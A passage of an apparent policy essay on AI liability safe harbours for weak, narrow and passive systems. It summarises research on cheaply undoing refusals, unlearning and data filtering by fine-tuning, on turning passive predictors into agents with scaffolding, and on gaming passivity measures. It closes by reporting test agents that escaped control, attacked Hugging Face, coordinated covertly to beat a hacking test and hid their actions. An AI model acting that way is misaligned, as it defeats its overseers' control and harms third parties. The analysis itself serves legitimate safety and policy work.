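Updates can make a model worse at some tasks even as it improves overall. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection of tasks. An update could therefore make an AI tutor worse at teaching but better at hacking, and a developer that retested only the tutoring might wrongly conclude that the system had become weaker. Retests at fixed intervals are also necessary because an unchanged model can reach expert level as tokens become cheaper and other people write better scaffolding.

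### Does weakness make a system safe?

The best reason to treat weak systems leniently is that people can supervise them. An expert who reads a weak system's work should notice its mistakes, but perhaps nobody can check the work of a system that outperforms every expert. Some disasters also seem to require great skill, and running many copies of a weak system would not necessarily make up for the skill it lacks.

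However, supervision works only if somebody checks, and that becomes impractical when a system can easily be copied many times. For example, a human fraudster who phones 50 people a day and deceives 4% of them has two victims a day. A weaker AI system might deceive only 1%, but 10,000 copies that each phone 200 people a day would deceive 20,000.

A system can better make up for low skill with many attempts when it can tell which ones worked. A hacking agent can try thousands of attacks and see at once which one works, so many poor attempts may do as much damage as one good one. A medical system that gives wrong advice doesn't find out that it was wrong, and asking it again may produce the same mistake. AISI's contrast between cybersecurity and HealthBench fits this pattern. Weakness is therefore poor evidence of safety for fraud and cyberattacks, where success is obvious, but better evidence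 where a system cannot check its own results.

A system's weakness can also cause harm. A system that diagnoses illness less accurately than doctors will miss more tumours than one that matches them, yet only the less accurate system would qualify for this safe harbour. The fault rule covers some of these cases, because selling a poor diagnostic system for use without a doctor may be careless. But if the maker gives proper warnings and takes reasonable care, patients bear the remaining loss. This does not defeat Aguirre's scheme, which aims mainly at systems that people might lose control of.

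### Germany's exemption for slow vehicles

German road traffic law has had a similar safe harbour for decades. Normally the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries caused in its operation. The law also presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. Section 8 of the Road Traffic Act (the Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG) exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, so the victim has to prove fault.

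The exemption depends on the speed the vehicle's construction allows. The owner of a sports car can't qualify by promising to drive at 15 kilometres an hour, whereas Aguirre's reference to intended tasks would let the tutor's developer qualify through a similar promise. German legislators also excluded any vehicle that is driving itself from the exemption, however slow it is.

Electric scooters then showed that speed is an incomplete measure of danger, even for a simple machine. Germany allowed them on its roads in June 2019, and their top speed of 20 kilometres an hour put them just inside the exemption for slow vehicles. A study by the German Aerospace Center found 5.5 accidents per million kilometres for such vehicles and 1.2 for bicycles, according to statements published by the pedestrians' association FUSS e.V. (2025). In *Drucksache 535/25* (2025), the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house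 of parliament, attributed the higher rate to the scooters' poorer stability and their use in busy city traffic.

The first two columns of figures below come from a bill by the federal government (Bundesregierung), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). The last column is their ratio.

| Year | Insured e-scooters | Claims by injured third parties or for their property | Claims per 1,000 scooters |
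|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 180,000 | 1,150 | 6.4 |
| 2022 | 764,000 | 4,200 | 5.5 |
| 2023 | 990,000 | 5,000 | 5.1 |

Claims per scooter fell by about a fifth, but total claims more than quadrupled because there were many more scooters. The same could happen with a weak AI system. Each copy might be as safe as when the agency approved it, or slightly safer, while the total harm grew with the number of copies.

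The government made the same economic argument as Shavell about the number of scooters that rental companies put on the street. Rented scooters made up about 20% of all scooters but caused about 40% of the damage to third parties. The bill also addressed a problem of proof. Victims often could not identify who had ridden or badly parked a rented scooter, and the rental company was rarely liable for the rider's fault. Someone harmed by an AI system may likewise know which company ran it but be unable to find the user or show what went wrong.

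Reform had wide support, but people disagreed over how far it should go. The German Road Safety Council, DVR (2024), asked the government to end the exemption for scooters. In 2022 a national conference of traffic lawyers had recommended ending it for slow farm and construction vehicles too, leaving only motorised wheelchairs exempt. The government kept the exemption for slow farm and construction vehicles because accidents involving tractors had not increased and a change would have raised difficult questions about insurance. It also kept the exemption for motorised wheelchairs because they were involved in few accidents and allow disabled people to take part in society.

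The lower house passed the bill on 9 July 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Strengere Haftungsregeln bei E-Scooter-Unfällen*, 2026), and the upper house let it through on 25 September. It takes effect on the first day of the quarter after its official publication (Hesse, *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*, 2026). The government expected it to add only a few euros to yearly insurance premiums of €25 to €35, so strict liability need not heavily burden makers of weak products when the harm is small and insurable.

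An AI system's ability is much harder to measure than a scooter's top speed, and the worst harm it could do is much larger. German law also caps strict liability for vehicles, normally at €5 million for injuries to people and €1 million for damage to property. But the reform is still some evidence that an exemption for weak systems should take account of how many are in use. Germany took seven years to act after the first scooters appeared, and a developer can make a million copies of a model far sooner. A statute could limit how many copies a developer may run under the safe harbour, or end the safe harbour for a product once claims against it pass a fixed total.

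## Narrow systems, built for a few fixed tasks

A system can qualify for the third safe harbour however capable it is. AlphaFold, the protein predictor, is too capable to qualify as weak, but Keep the Future Human treats it as lacking strong generality, along with self-driving cars and image generators. GPT-4 counts as general. To qualify, a system must have a limited range of tasks, and its developer must have designed and trained it for those tasks. A chatbot instructed to discuss only train times would not qualify, because nobody trained it for that alone.

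Aguirre also classes MuZero as general, but the label could refer to either the learning method or the trained system. The same method mastered chess, Go and many video games, but each trained copy plays only one game. A court would have to judge the copy that caused the harm, so a statute should apply the test to the trained system rather than to the learning method.

### Why narrowness might justify a milder rule

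If a system does only four things, its developer can list the ways each could go wrong and test for them. Courts can compare the developer's precautions with those of other firms that make similar products. Many such products already have a regulator, as cars do. Reasonable care should therefore leave less risk than it would for a general system.

A system with one task can have many uses. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but researchers can use those shapes to design medicines, industrial enzymes or poisons, and its developer can't list every possible use. The case for a safe harbour is therefore stronger for systems whose output is the finished service, such as steering a car, than for tools used at the start of a long research project.

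### Three ways to make a system narrow

A developer can build a specialised system by training it only on data for its tasks. It can also make a trimmed model by withholding some subjects from a general model's training data or removing the knowledge afterwards. Or it can leave a general model intact and restrict it with instructions, refusals or filters, as the maker of the maths tutor in the previous section did. Customers may not notice any difference, but the missing abilities are much easier to restore in some of these systems than in others.

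A model restricted by refusal training or output filters still has the underlying abilities, as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone who controls the software can delete an instruction or disconnect a filter without further training. Refusals trained into the weights take a little more effort to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards added after training within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the model). Fine-tuning can also disable a safeguard by accident. In the paper's tests, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary text from Wikipedia.

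Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, is also easy to reverse. Roland and colleagues applied one unlearning method to a model with 800 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on about half a million tokens from each forbidden subject. This reversed most of the unlearning with about 0.003% as much text as the original training.

Withholding the data from the start works better than removing the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training set. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their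 largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Restoring its medical ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as for a model that had lost its medical knowledge through unlearning.

Data filtering looks less secure given how little an attack might cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning attacks would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. They treat this as roughly the price of undoing the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stress that their models resisted the attack. Either way, O'Brien's experiment doesn't show that the filter would withstand an attacker with a few thousand dollars. The filtered models could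 also answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a user with the right document might not need to fine-tune the model.

Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein language models, specialised systems that learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, leaving viral proteins and their close relatives out of the data for some of them. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, but left them about as good with other proteins. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, needed at most 24 exaFLOPs (2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations) to match an unfiltered model. That is about 0.4% of the computation used to train it, and would cost less than $80.

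Extending a specialised system to a neighbouring task can therefore take little computation. Turning a protein model into a general assistant would be much harder, because it has never learned a human language. None of these experiments measured how much computation that would take, but it would probably be close to the amount needed to train a language model from scratch. The European Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, which is about 4,000 times as much computation as Maiwald's team needed to restore the viral abilities.

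| Experiment | How the model lost the ability | What happened under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues, 800 million parameters | Unlearning after training | About 0.5 million tokens per subject restored most of it |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medical tokens withheld | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Biology documents withheld | The model resisted 305 million tokens, at about $50 a run |
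| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Viral proteins withheld | At most 24 exaFLOPs, or $80, restored it |

Only specialised systems should get this safe harbour. Restricted models don't meet Aguirre's definition, and users can remove the restriction too easily. Trimmed models are still general, since a chatbot that knows no virology can write code, plan a journey and argue about law. The experiments on trimmed models removed a few subjects and tried to preserve everything else, whereas making a general model narrow would mean removing nearly everything. Filtering could still help a developer show that its model is weak at a dangerous task.

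This rule would exclude many products that seem narrow. A company that wants to summarise X-ray reports will often get better results by adapting a general model than by training a small one from scratch. Denying that company the safe harbour may push it towards a worse product. The company could still claim another safe harbour, for example by showing that the system can hardly act without a doctor. Relying on another safe harbour seems better than letting a company call a general model narrow because of its instructions.

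### Testing a claim of narrowness

Suppose a company has trained a protein model to improve enzymes for washing powder. It would first declare the system's tasks, including their inputs and outputs. "Designing proteins" would be too broad, while "predicting how a mutation changes the stability of a bacterial enzyme" would be specific enough to test. The company would also have to show that its training data matched the declared tasks.

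The agency would then test the system on tasks outside the list. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research service, propose a way to measure generality. They suggest testing four broad abilities:

- finding relevant information
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning and forming abstractions
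- reasoning with logic and numbers

Evaluators rate each test question for how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. To compute this level, evaluators leave out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that poor arithmetic isn't mistaken for poor comprehension. Burden and colleagues would also calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 10 could answer a question at level 1, and about one in 100 could answer a question at level 2.

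The agency would have to combine the four levels into one score. Burden and colleagues compare several kinds of average without choosing one, but the choice matters for a safe harbour, as two invented systems show:

| System | Levels in the four abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Modest generalist | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

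The arithmetic mean doesn't distinguish between the two. The other two averages give more weight to low scores, so they are better for identifying a specialist.

The enzyme model can't take most of these tests because it can't read or write ordinary language. That is good evidence that it is narrow, provided the limit is in the model itself. A general model would also seem unable to write an essay if its interface showed only "benign" or "malignant", so evaluators should test the model without the interface. They would also need tests close to the declared tasks. The four abilities were chosen from a list of 14 that included planning and navigation, and testing them would not reveal whether an enzyme model can also handle tasks involving viruses.

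Finally, the agency would measure how much it costs to widen the system. Roland and colleagues use a measure called the compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and a filtered model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did after 20,000. The filtered model's ratio for virology is then:

20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2

Evaluators can fine-tune the filtered model on a fixed amount of virology text and calculate the ratio again. If the ratio rises to 0.9, the ability was easy to restore.

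The measure can also reveal poor filtering. In one of Roland's experiments, half the training data had no subject labels, so the filter missed much of the forbidden text. The filtered models had an average ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. The ratio was 0.60 for another design in the same experiment, which stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part of the network. A developer that uses this design should have to delete those parts before release, because anyone who has them can switch them back on.

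Roland's team used a fixed budget of half a million tokens, which represents an attacker with few resources. A safe-harbour test should allow much more, since Maiwald's team fine-tuned on as many as 1.3 billion tokens. The agency could set the budget in dollars and compare the fine-tuned model with a freely available model fine-tuned for the same amount. If $10,000 of fine-tuning turns the enzyme model into a mediocre programmer but turns a free language model into a good one, nobody would choose the enzyme model for programming, so its developer has not made a general system noticeably easier to obtain.

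The evaluators should also try fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained 63% of the performance it had lost to filtering at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. It still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same extra training. Withholding the dangerous data therefore doesn't fully prevent a system from becoming broader. The agency should also test the complete product, because a developer could combine several narrow models into one broad system.

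### The European Union's working definition

The EU's AI Act also has to separate general models from narrow ones, because it places special duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under its July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions, and the guidelines aren't legally binding. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* adds that models limited to transcribing speech or sharpening images are excluded even if they meet the criterion, and that an earlier draft set the compute threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

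The next table compares this rule with Aguirre's idea of generality, assuming that each model's training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Aguirre does not discuss speech transcription, so its entry is an inference.

| Model | Aguirre | EU working rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | General | General-purpose |
| Text-to-image generator | Not general | General-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | Probably narrow | Not general-purpose |
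| Protein-shape predictor | Not general | Outside the rule |

The requirement about outputs is useful because size alone can be a misleading sign of generality. Burden and colleagues quote a passage in the Act's preamble which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on enough data in the usual way, should count as general. Read literally, this would include Maiwald's largest protein model, even though it can't write a sentence.

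The compute line also misses some general models. By the formula in the compute section, O'Brien's language models used about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is above the draft line but below the final one. Yet these models can answer questions on subjects from law to history. Regulators could still cover them under the exception for small models with significant generality. Such mistakes would matter more in a liability scheme than they do in the EU, where the basic duties mainly concern documentation and copyright.

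Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Maiwald's team restored the missing viral abilities with about 0.4% of the original compute. A one-third threshold would be far too high for deciding whether a system is still narrow, though it may be sensible for assigning paperwork. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at changes in behaviour, which would suit a safe harbour better.

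### When a narrow system is dangerous

The main objection to this safe harbour is that a system with a single skill can do great harm. Biological design models are the clearest example. They help researchers predict how proteins behave and design new ones, which is valuable for medicine, but they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers usually publish these models' weights, and that the models are smaller than leading general systems and so easier to share and modify.

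Maiwald's tests measured how well models performed on tasks involving viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm, and there is no accepted way yet to estimate that risk from the test results. To cause harm, a person would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But the worst case is an epidemic, so even a small increase in its probability could leave more residual risk than most general chatbots do. The economic argument for the safe harbour fails for such a system, because reasonable care would not make it nearly harmless.

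Aguirre recognises the problem in a footnote, writing that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive", should probably face more scrutiny than its general abilities would suggest. But the footnote concerns the later system of regulation. Under the liability scheme as written, the virology system would face only the ordinary fault rule.

Removing such systems from the narrow safe harbour would not be enough to make their developers strictly liable. A model that only scores proteins is also passive, so its developer could claim the safe harbour for passive systems instead. Even without any safe harbour, the developer would not face strict liability, because the model is capable but neither autonomous nor general. To impose strict liability, a legislature would need a separate rule that covered listed dangers regardless of a system's other properties.

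That rule would be hard to draft. If it covered every protein model that someone could adapt to viruses for $80, it would also cover the washing-powder model and much ordinary research. Limiting it to models that add to what is already freely available would weaken it with each dangerous release, because the next model would add less. The best compromise is probably to cover systems that reach expert level on a listed dangerous task after modest fine-tuning, and to compare them with the free models available on a fixed date. The washing-powder model would then be exempt unless cheap fine-tuning also brought it to expert level on a listed virus task.

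Even a well-drawn rule might rarely lead to compensation, because victims of an outbreak, like victims of a cyberattack, might be unable to show which published model was used. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to give them dangerous abilities. Their results partly support data controls. When they withheld data on only some families of viruses, a model with 650 million parameters did worse mainly on those families, so it had not learned much about them from the others. But most of the relevant data is already public, so such controls would work mainly for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

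## Passive systems, which can do little without a human

The fourth safe harbour covers passive systems, even those as skilled as an expert and as general as GPT-4. Keep the Future Human calls a system passive if it is "very limited in its ability – even under modest modification" to take actions or carry out complex tasks with many steps without direct human involvement and control.

Under the second half of that definition, a mathematics model that works alone on a proof for three days isn't passive, even if it sends no emails and spends no money, because it has completed a complex task with many steps. That is probably the right result, because a model that can keep a long piece of work on course already has the hardest skill an agent needs. Aguirre's wording also avoids the word "agent". As late as September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote only that the term might finally have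 a definition agreed widely enough to be useful.

### What counts as a modest modification

Without the words about modification, a developer could qualify just by leaving out the tools. The usual way to turn a chatbot into an agent is scaffolding, in which a program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result, and repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Scaffolding requires only the model's answers, so an ordinary customer can add it to a closed model, whereas fine-tuning, which can widen a narrow system, requires the model's weights or the developer's help. Scaffolding also takes no training computation, so a legal definition of "modest" as a share of the original training compute would not count scaffolding at all. A limit in money and engineers' time would work better.

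Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. Programmers put it into such loops soon after its release in 2023, but the resulting agents kept losing track of their tasks. GPT-4 was passive because it lacked skill, not tools. The leading models of 2026 have the skill, as their time horizons of up to 27 hours show, so probably none of them would qualify, even as a chat-only version.

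### Why a human decision might justify a milder rule

Suppose a passive system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a hospital pharmacist dispenses it. The patient can ask why the pharmacist did not notice, what the hospital had told its staff about the system, and whether the developer had warned of such mistakes. If an agent had ordered and dispensed the drug by itself, the patient would have to look for carelessness in the design of a model that nobody fully understands. Aguirre's main argument for strict liability, that fault is hard to trace, is weaker when a person made the final decision.

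A human decision can also supply intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports on a Senate hearing where the law professor Paul Ohm said hacking laws might be of limited use against AI agents. He said these laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for people, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A person who breaks into a bank on a passive system's advice still has the intent that criminal law requires.

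Another argument is based on fairness. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that it wrongs people to hand over tasks that call for human care to instruments that cannot care, even if doing so is efficient and low-risk. On this theory, a pharmacist who uses a passive system as one source of advice has not handed the task over, but one who approves every recommendation without reading it has.

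But the person who makes the final decision is not always the one most at fault. Tschider points out in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people also choose the data and design, test and tune the system. A hurried pharmacist is easy to identify and may get the blame for an error that better testing would have prevented. Passivity makes it easier to trace fault to someone, but it may draw attention away from the developer's fault.

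### The debate over tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group now called MIRI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which is far better than a person at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", according to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that such a tool would not be easy to build, and that it was not obvious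 that AGI would or should take that form.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar system, an oracle that only answers questions. According to the writer Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom's worries included that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions or influence the world to make it easier to predict, and that people could misuse even a safe one. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the most efficient plan may find that its owner's most valuable resource is the tool itself. For example, someone who asks for the cheapest way to run a warehouse may get a plan that puts the AI in charge.

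Gwern's own argument is that people will prefer agents even if tools are safer, partly because waiting for a person is slow. Suppose human review takes a share h of the time a job needs, and a better AI does the rest s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If human review takes 10% of the time a job needs, an AI that does the rest 100 times faster makes the whole job only about nine times faster, and no AI can make it more than ten times faster. In high-speed trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets better.

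Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than passive systems. A system that can choose which data to examine, which tools to use and how long to think can learn more from the same resources, much as a clinical trial that can stop early often needs fewer patients. An agent can also do anything a passive system can, because it can choose not to act.

The commercial prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it. The claim about intelligence is harder to settle, since models get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no action. But either answer is a problem for this safe harbour. If the highest ability requires training a model to act, passive systems will lag behind. If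 prediction alone is enough, a passive system can be extremely capable, but a little scaffolding may turn it into an agent.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* extends the second possibility. Models that plan well but do not act may be harmless at first, yet make any agents built later much more powerful from the start. The essay considers whether it would be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners. Speeding up work on agents, the dangerous part, seems a poor remedy, but the worry is a good reason to keep the words about modification. Without them, a safe harbour would reward developers for building these planners.

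### Scientist AI

The fullest current design for a capable system that is not an agent comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Each is a matter of degree. For example, a kitchen scale has few affordances because it can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access has more because it can send emails and run code. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while keeping goal-directedness and affordances low.

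Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the system would work:

1. Software labels the training data. It records most text as a claim that somebody made, and reserves plain statements of fact for things like measurements and mathematical proofs. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat".
2. Training produces a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data. A second component suggests possible explanations, which the Predictor evaluates to improve its estimate.
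3. Nothing in training depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.
4. When somebody asks a question, separate code asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

The third step is meant to prevent hidden goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A system rewarded when its forecasts came true might likewise learn to make them come true, but one that learns only from a fixed collection of past data gets no reward for changing the future.

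LawZero illustrates the fourth step with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this answer would cause harm at 30%. If the chance of the same harm without an answer were 1%, a figure added here for illustration, the answer would multiply the odds of harm by:

(0.30/0.70) / (0.01/0.99) ≈ 42

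The system would then return no prediction.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose chance of causing a specified harm, despite the check in the fourth step, is above a chosen threshold:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors were sorted into groups with similar training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Neither R nor C has been measured, but LawZero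 has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind these arguments.

The system does not exist yet. The July 2026 paper sets out what the labelling software must do but gives no finished method for doing it. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. These will first be used to check the actions of other companies' models and block harmful actions. An agent with such a check attached would still be an agent, so it would not qualify for this safe harbour.

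Critics say the design draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on Scientist AI, describes a model that rates chess moves. This classifier becomes a chess player once somebody plays whichever move it rates highest, though the model itself hasn't changed. A defender of the design replies that the dangerous systems are those whose training selects outputs for their effects. An oracle trained only to be accurate gives the same answer whatever the user plans to do with it. The defender accepts, however, that scaffolding with feedback from the world could in principle make an oracle dangerous.

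The reply is a good defence against hidden goals, but Aguirre's condition depends on what a system can do, whatever its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and feeding back the result of each action. This looks like a modest modification, since a program that did this and compared 20 possible actions at each of 100 steps would need only 2,000 questions.

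Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access for this reason. Members of the public could ask only factual questions, not what an expert would do in their position. Scientist AI could therefore count as passive if it were offered only as a well-guarded service. It probably would not if LawZero published the weights or thieves stole them, because people can use a powerful predictor to pursue their own goals even if it has none.

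### Measuring passivity

Engineers rate the autonomy of cars on a scale from 0 to 5, based on how much the driver still has to do. At level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time, while at level 3 they only have to take over on request. A similar scale for AI could run from systems whose users carry out every action themselves, through systems that ask for approval before each action or plan, to systems that report only after acting.

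Only the lowest level clearly fits Aguirre's definition. Requiring a human's approval before each action is a useful precaution, but it doesn't make a system passive, because the system can already act and a programmer could automate the approvals.

An agency would need several measurements, because a developer could make any one of them look low:

| Measure | What evaluators record | How a developer could make it look low |
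|---|---|---|
| Steps without approval | Actions between one human decision and the next | Ask the user to approve a 200-step plan once |
| Length of unsupervised tasks | How long a person would need for the work done between decisions | Interrupt the work with trivial questions |
| Permissions | What the system can read, change, spend or delete | Let it work through the user's own accounts |
| Effort to convert | Money and time needed to make a working agent | Test it with poor scaffolding |

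The first three describe the product as its developer ships it. They affect how much harm the product can do by itself, and evaluators can check them from logs and settings. The fourth should usually decide the case because it tests the words about modification.

The agency could give two engineers two weeks, $20,000 of computing time and the best free scaffolding, and ask them to make the system do a set of jobs, such as repairing software or running a small online shop, without human help. The engineers should be allowed to use AI coding tools, as anyone else would. The agency would have to update the test every year as tools improve.

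The scaffolding may contain another model that does most of the planning, so evaluators should also run the same jobs without the system under test. If the agent completes 60% of them with a protein predictor attached and 59% without it, the predictor has added almost nothing and still counts as passive. If a general model raises the score from 20% to 60%, it is supplying the ability to act and should not qualify as passive.

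Training records would also help. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that developers now put models through "agentic training", in which the models learn by trial and error to use software tools and complete tasks. A model keeps what it learned when the developer removes the tools, so the agency should presume that a model trained this way is not passive unless the conversion test shows otherwise.

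### When approval becomes a formality

The case for this safe harbour assumes that people think before they act on a system's output. Gwern argues that they check less as they come to trust it, and cites drivers who follow navigation directions and military drone pilots whose control has eroded under the pressure of work. In chess contests that paired people with computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, were deciding more and more games.

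These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how often people miss a bad recommendation. Gwern also mentions that human error now causes most airline accidents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accidents that pilots prevent aren't recorded.

Even a moderate loss of attention would matter. Suppose a system recommends 500 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 125 harmful recommendations over 250 working days. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets through about 12. If the reviewer's attention slips after months of harmless recommendations and they catch only 40%, they let through 75. It would still be true that a person approved every action taken.

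An agency could measure this by slipping known bad recommendations into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer approves. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. A developer cannot control how attentive every customer's staff are, but it could limit approvals per hour, require reasons for risky ones, and run such tests where customers agree. If reviewers still approved nearly everything, the safe harbour should end for that use of the product, because they would no longer be making a real decision.

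### Harm from advice alone

Some passive systems do harm even though every user makes a real decision. Gwern points out that navigation apps can make traffic worse when thousands of drivers follow directions that are sensible for each of them. No driver is careless, and it may be impossible to say which one caused the delay, so the drivers' decisions do not make fault easier to trace.

In other cases, the system has misled the person making the decision. Bengio explains that training on human approval rewards models for telling people what they want to hear, which can strengthen false beliefs and raw emotions, sometimes with tragic results. Be Giant cites an OpenAI estimate that more than a million people a week show possible signs of serious self-harm in conversations with ChatGPT. Many users may therefore be in no state to weigh the chatbot's advice or act as an independent check on it,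 though the figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused their distress.

Strict liability for all bad advice would go too far, because developers would have to pay for the harm it caused even when they had been careful. The fault rule can handle the clearest cases, particularly if courts let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, as Ramakrishnan proposes. A passive system that gives expert advice on weapons may need the same separate rule as a narrow one.

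### Agents that were never for sale

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack on 26 August. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two. METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, looking for ways to get past a common test of hacking ability.

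No person could have approved each step. Spending ten seconds on each of those messages and files would have taken about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

Roll Call reports that AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have since introduced a liability bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Even before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped their test environments, and some had tried to hide what they had done. METR's report covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google,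 Meta and OpenAI.

A developer could run a model as hundreds of agents during testing, then remove the tools and sell it as a service that only answers questions. If the service qualified as passive and the safe harbour covered the model in every form, a company that the agents had attacked during testing would have to prove that the developer was careless, even though it had never dealt with the passive version. The safe harbour should cover only the version and uses that the agency approved. The developer would remain strictly liable for what the same model did when the developer ran it internally as an agent.

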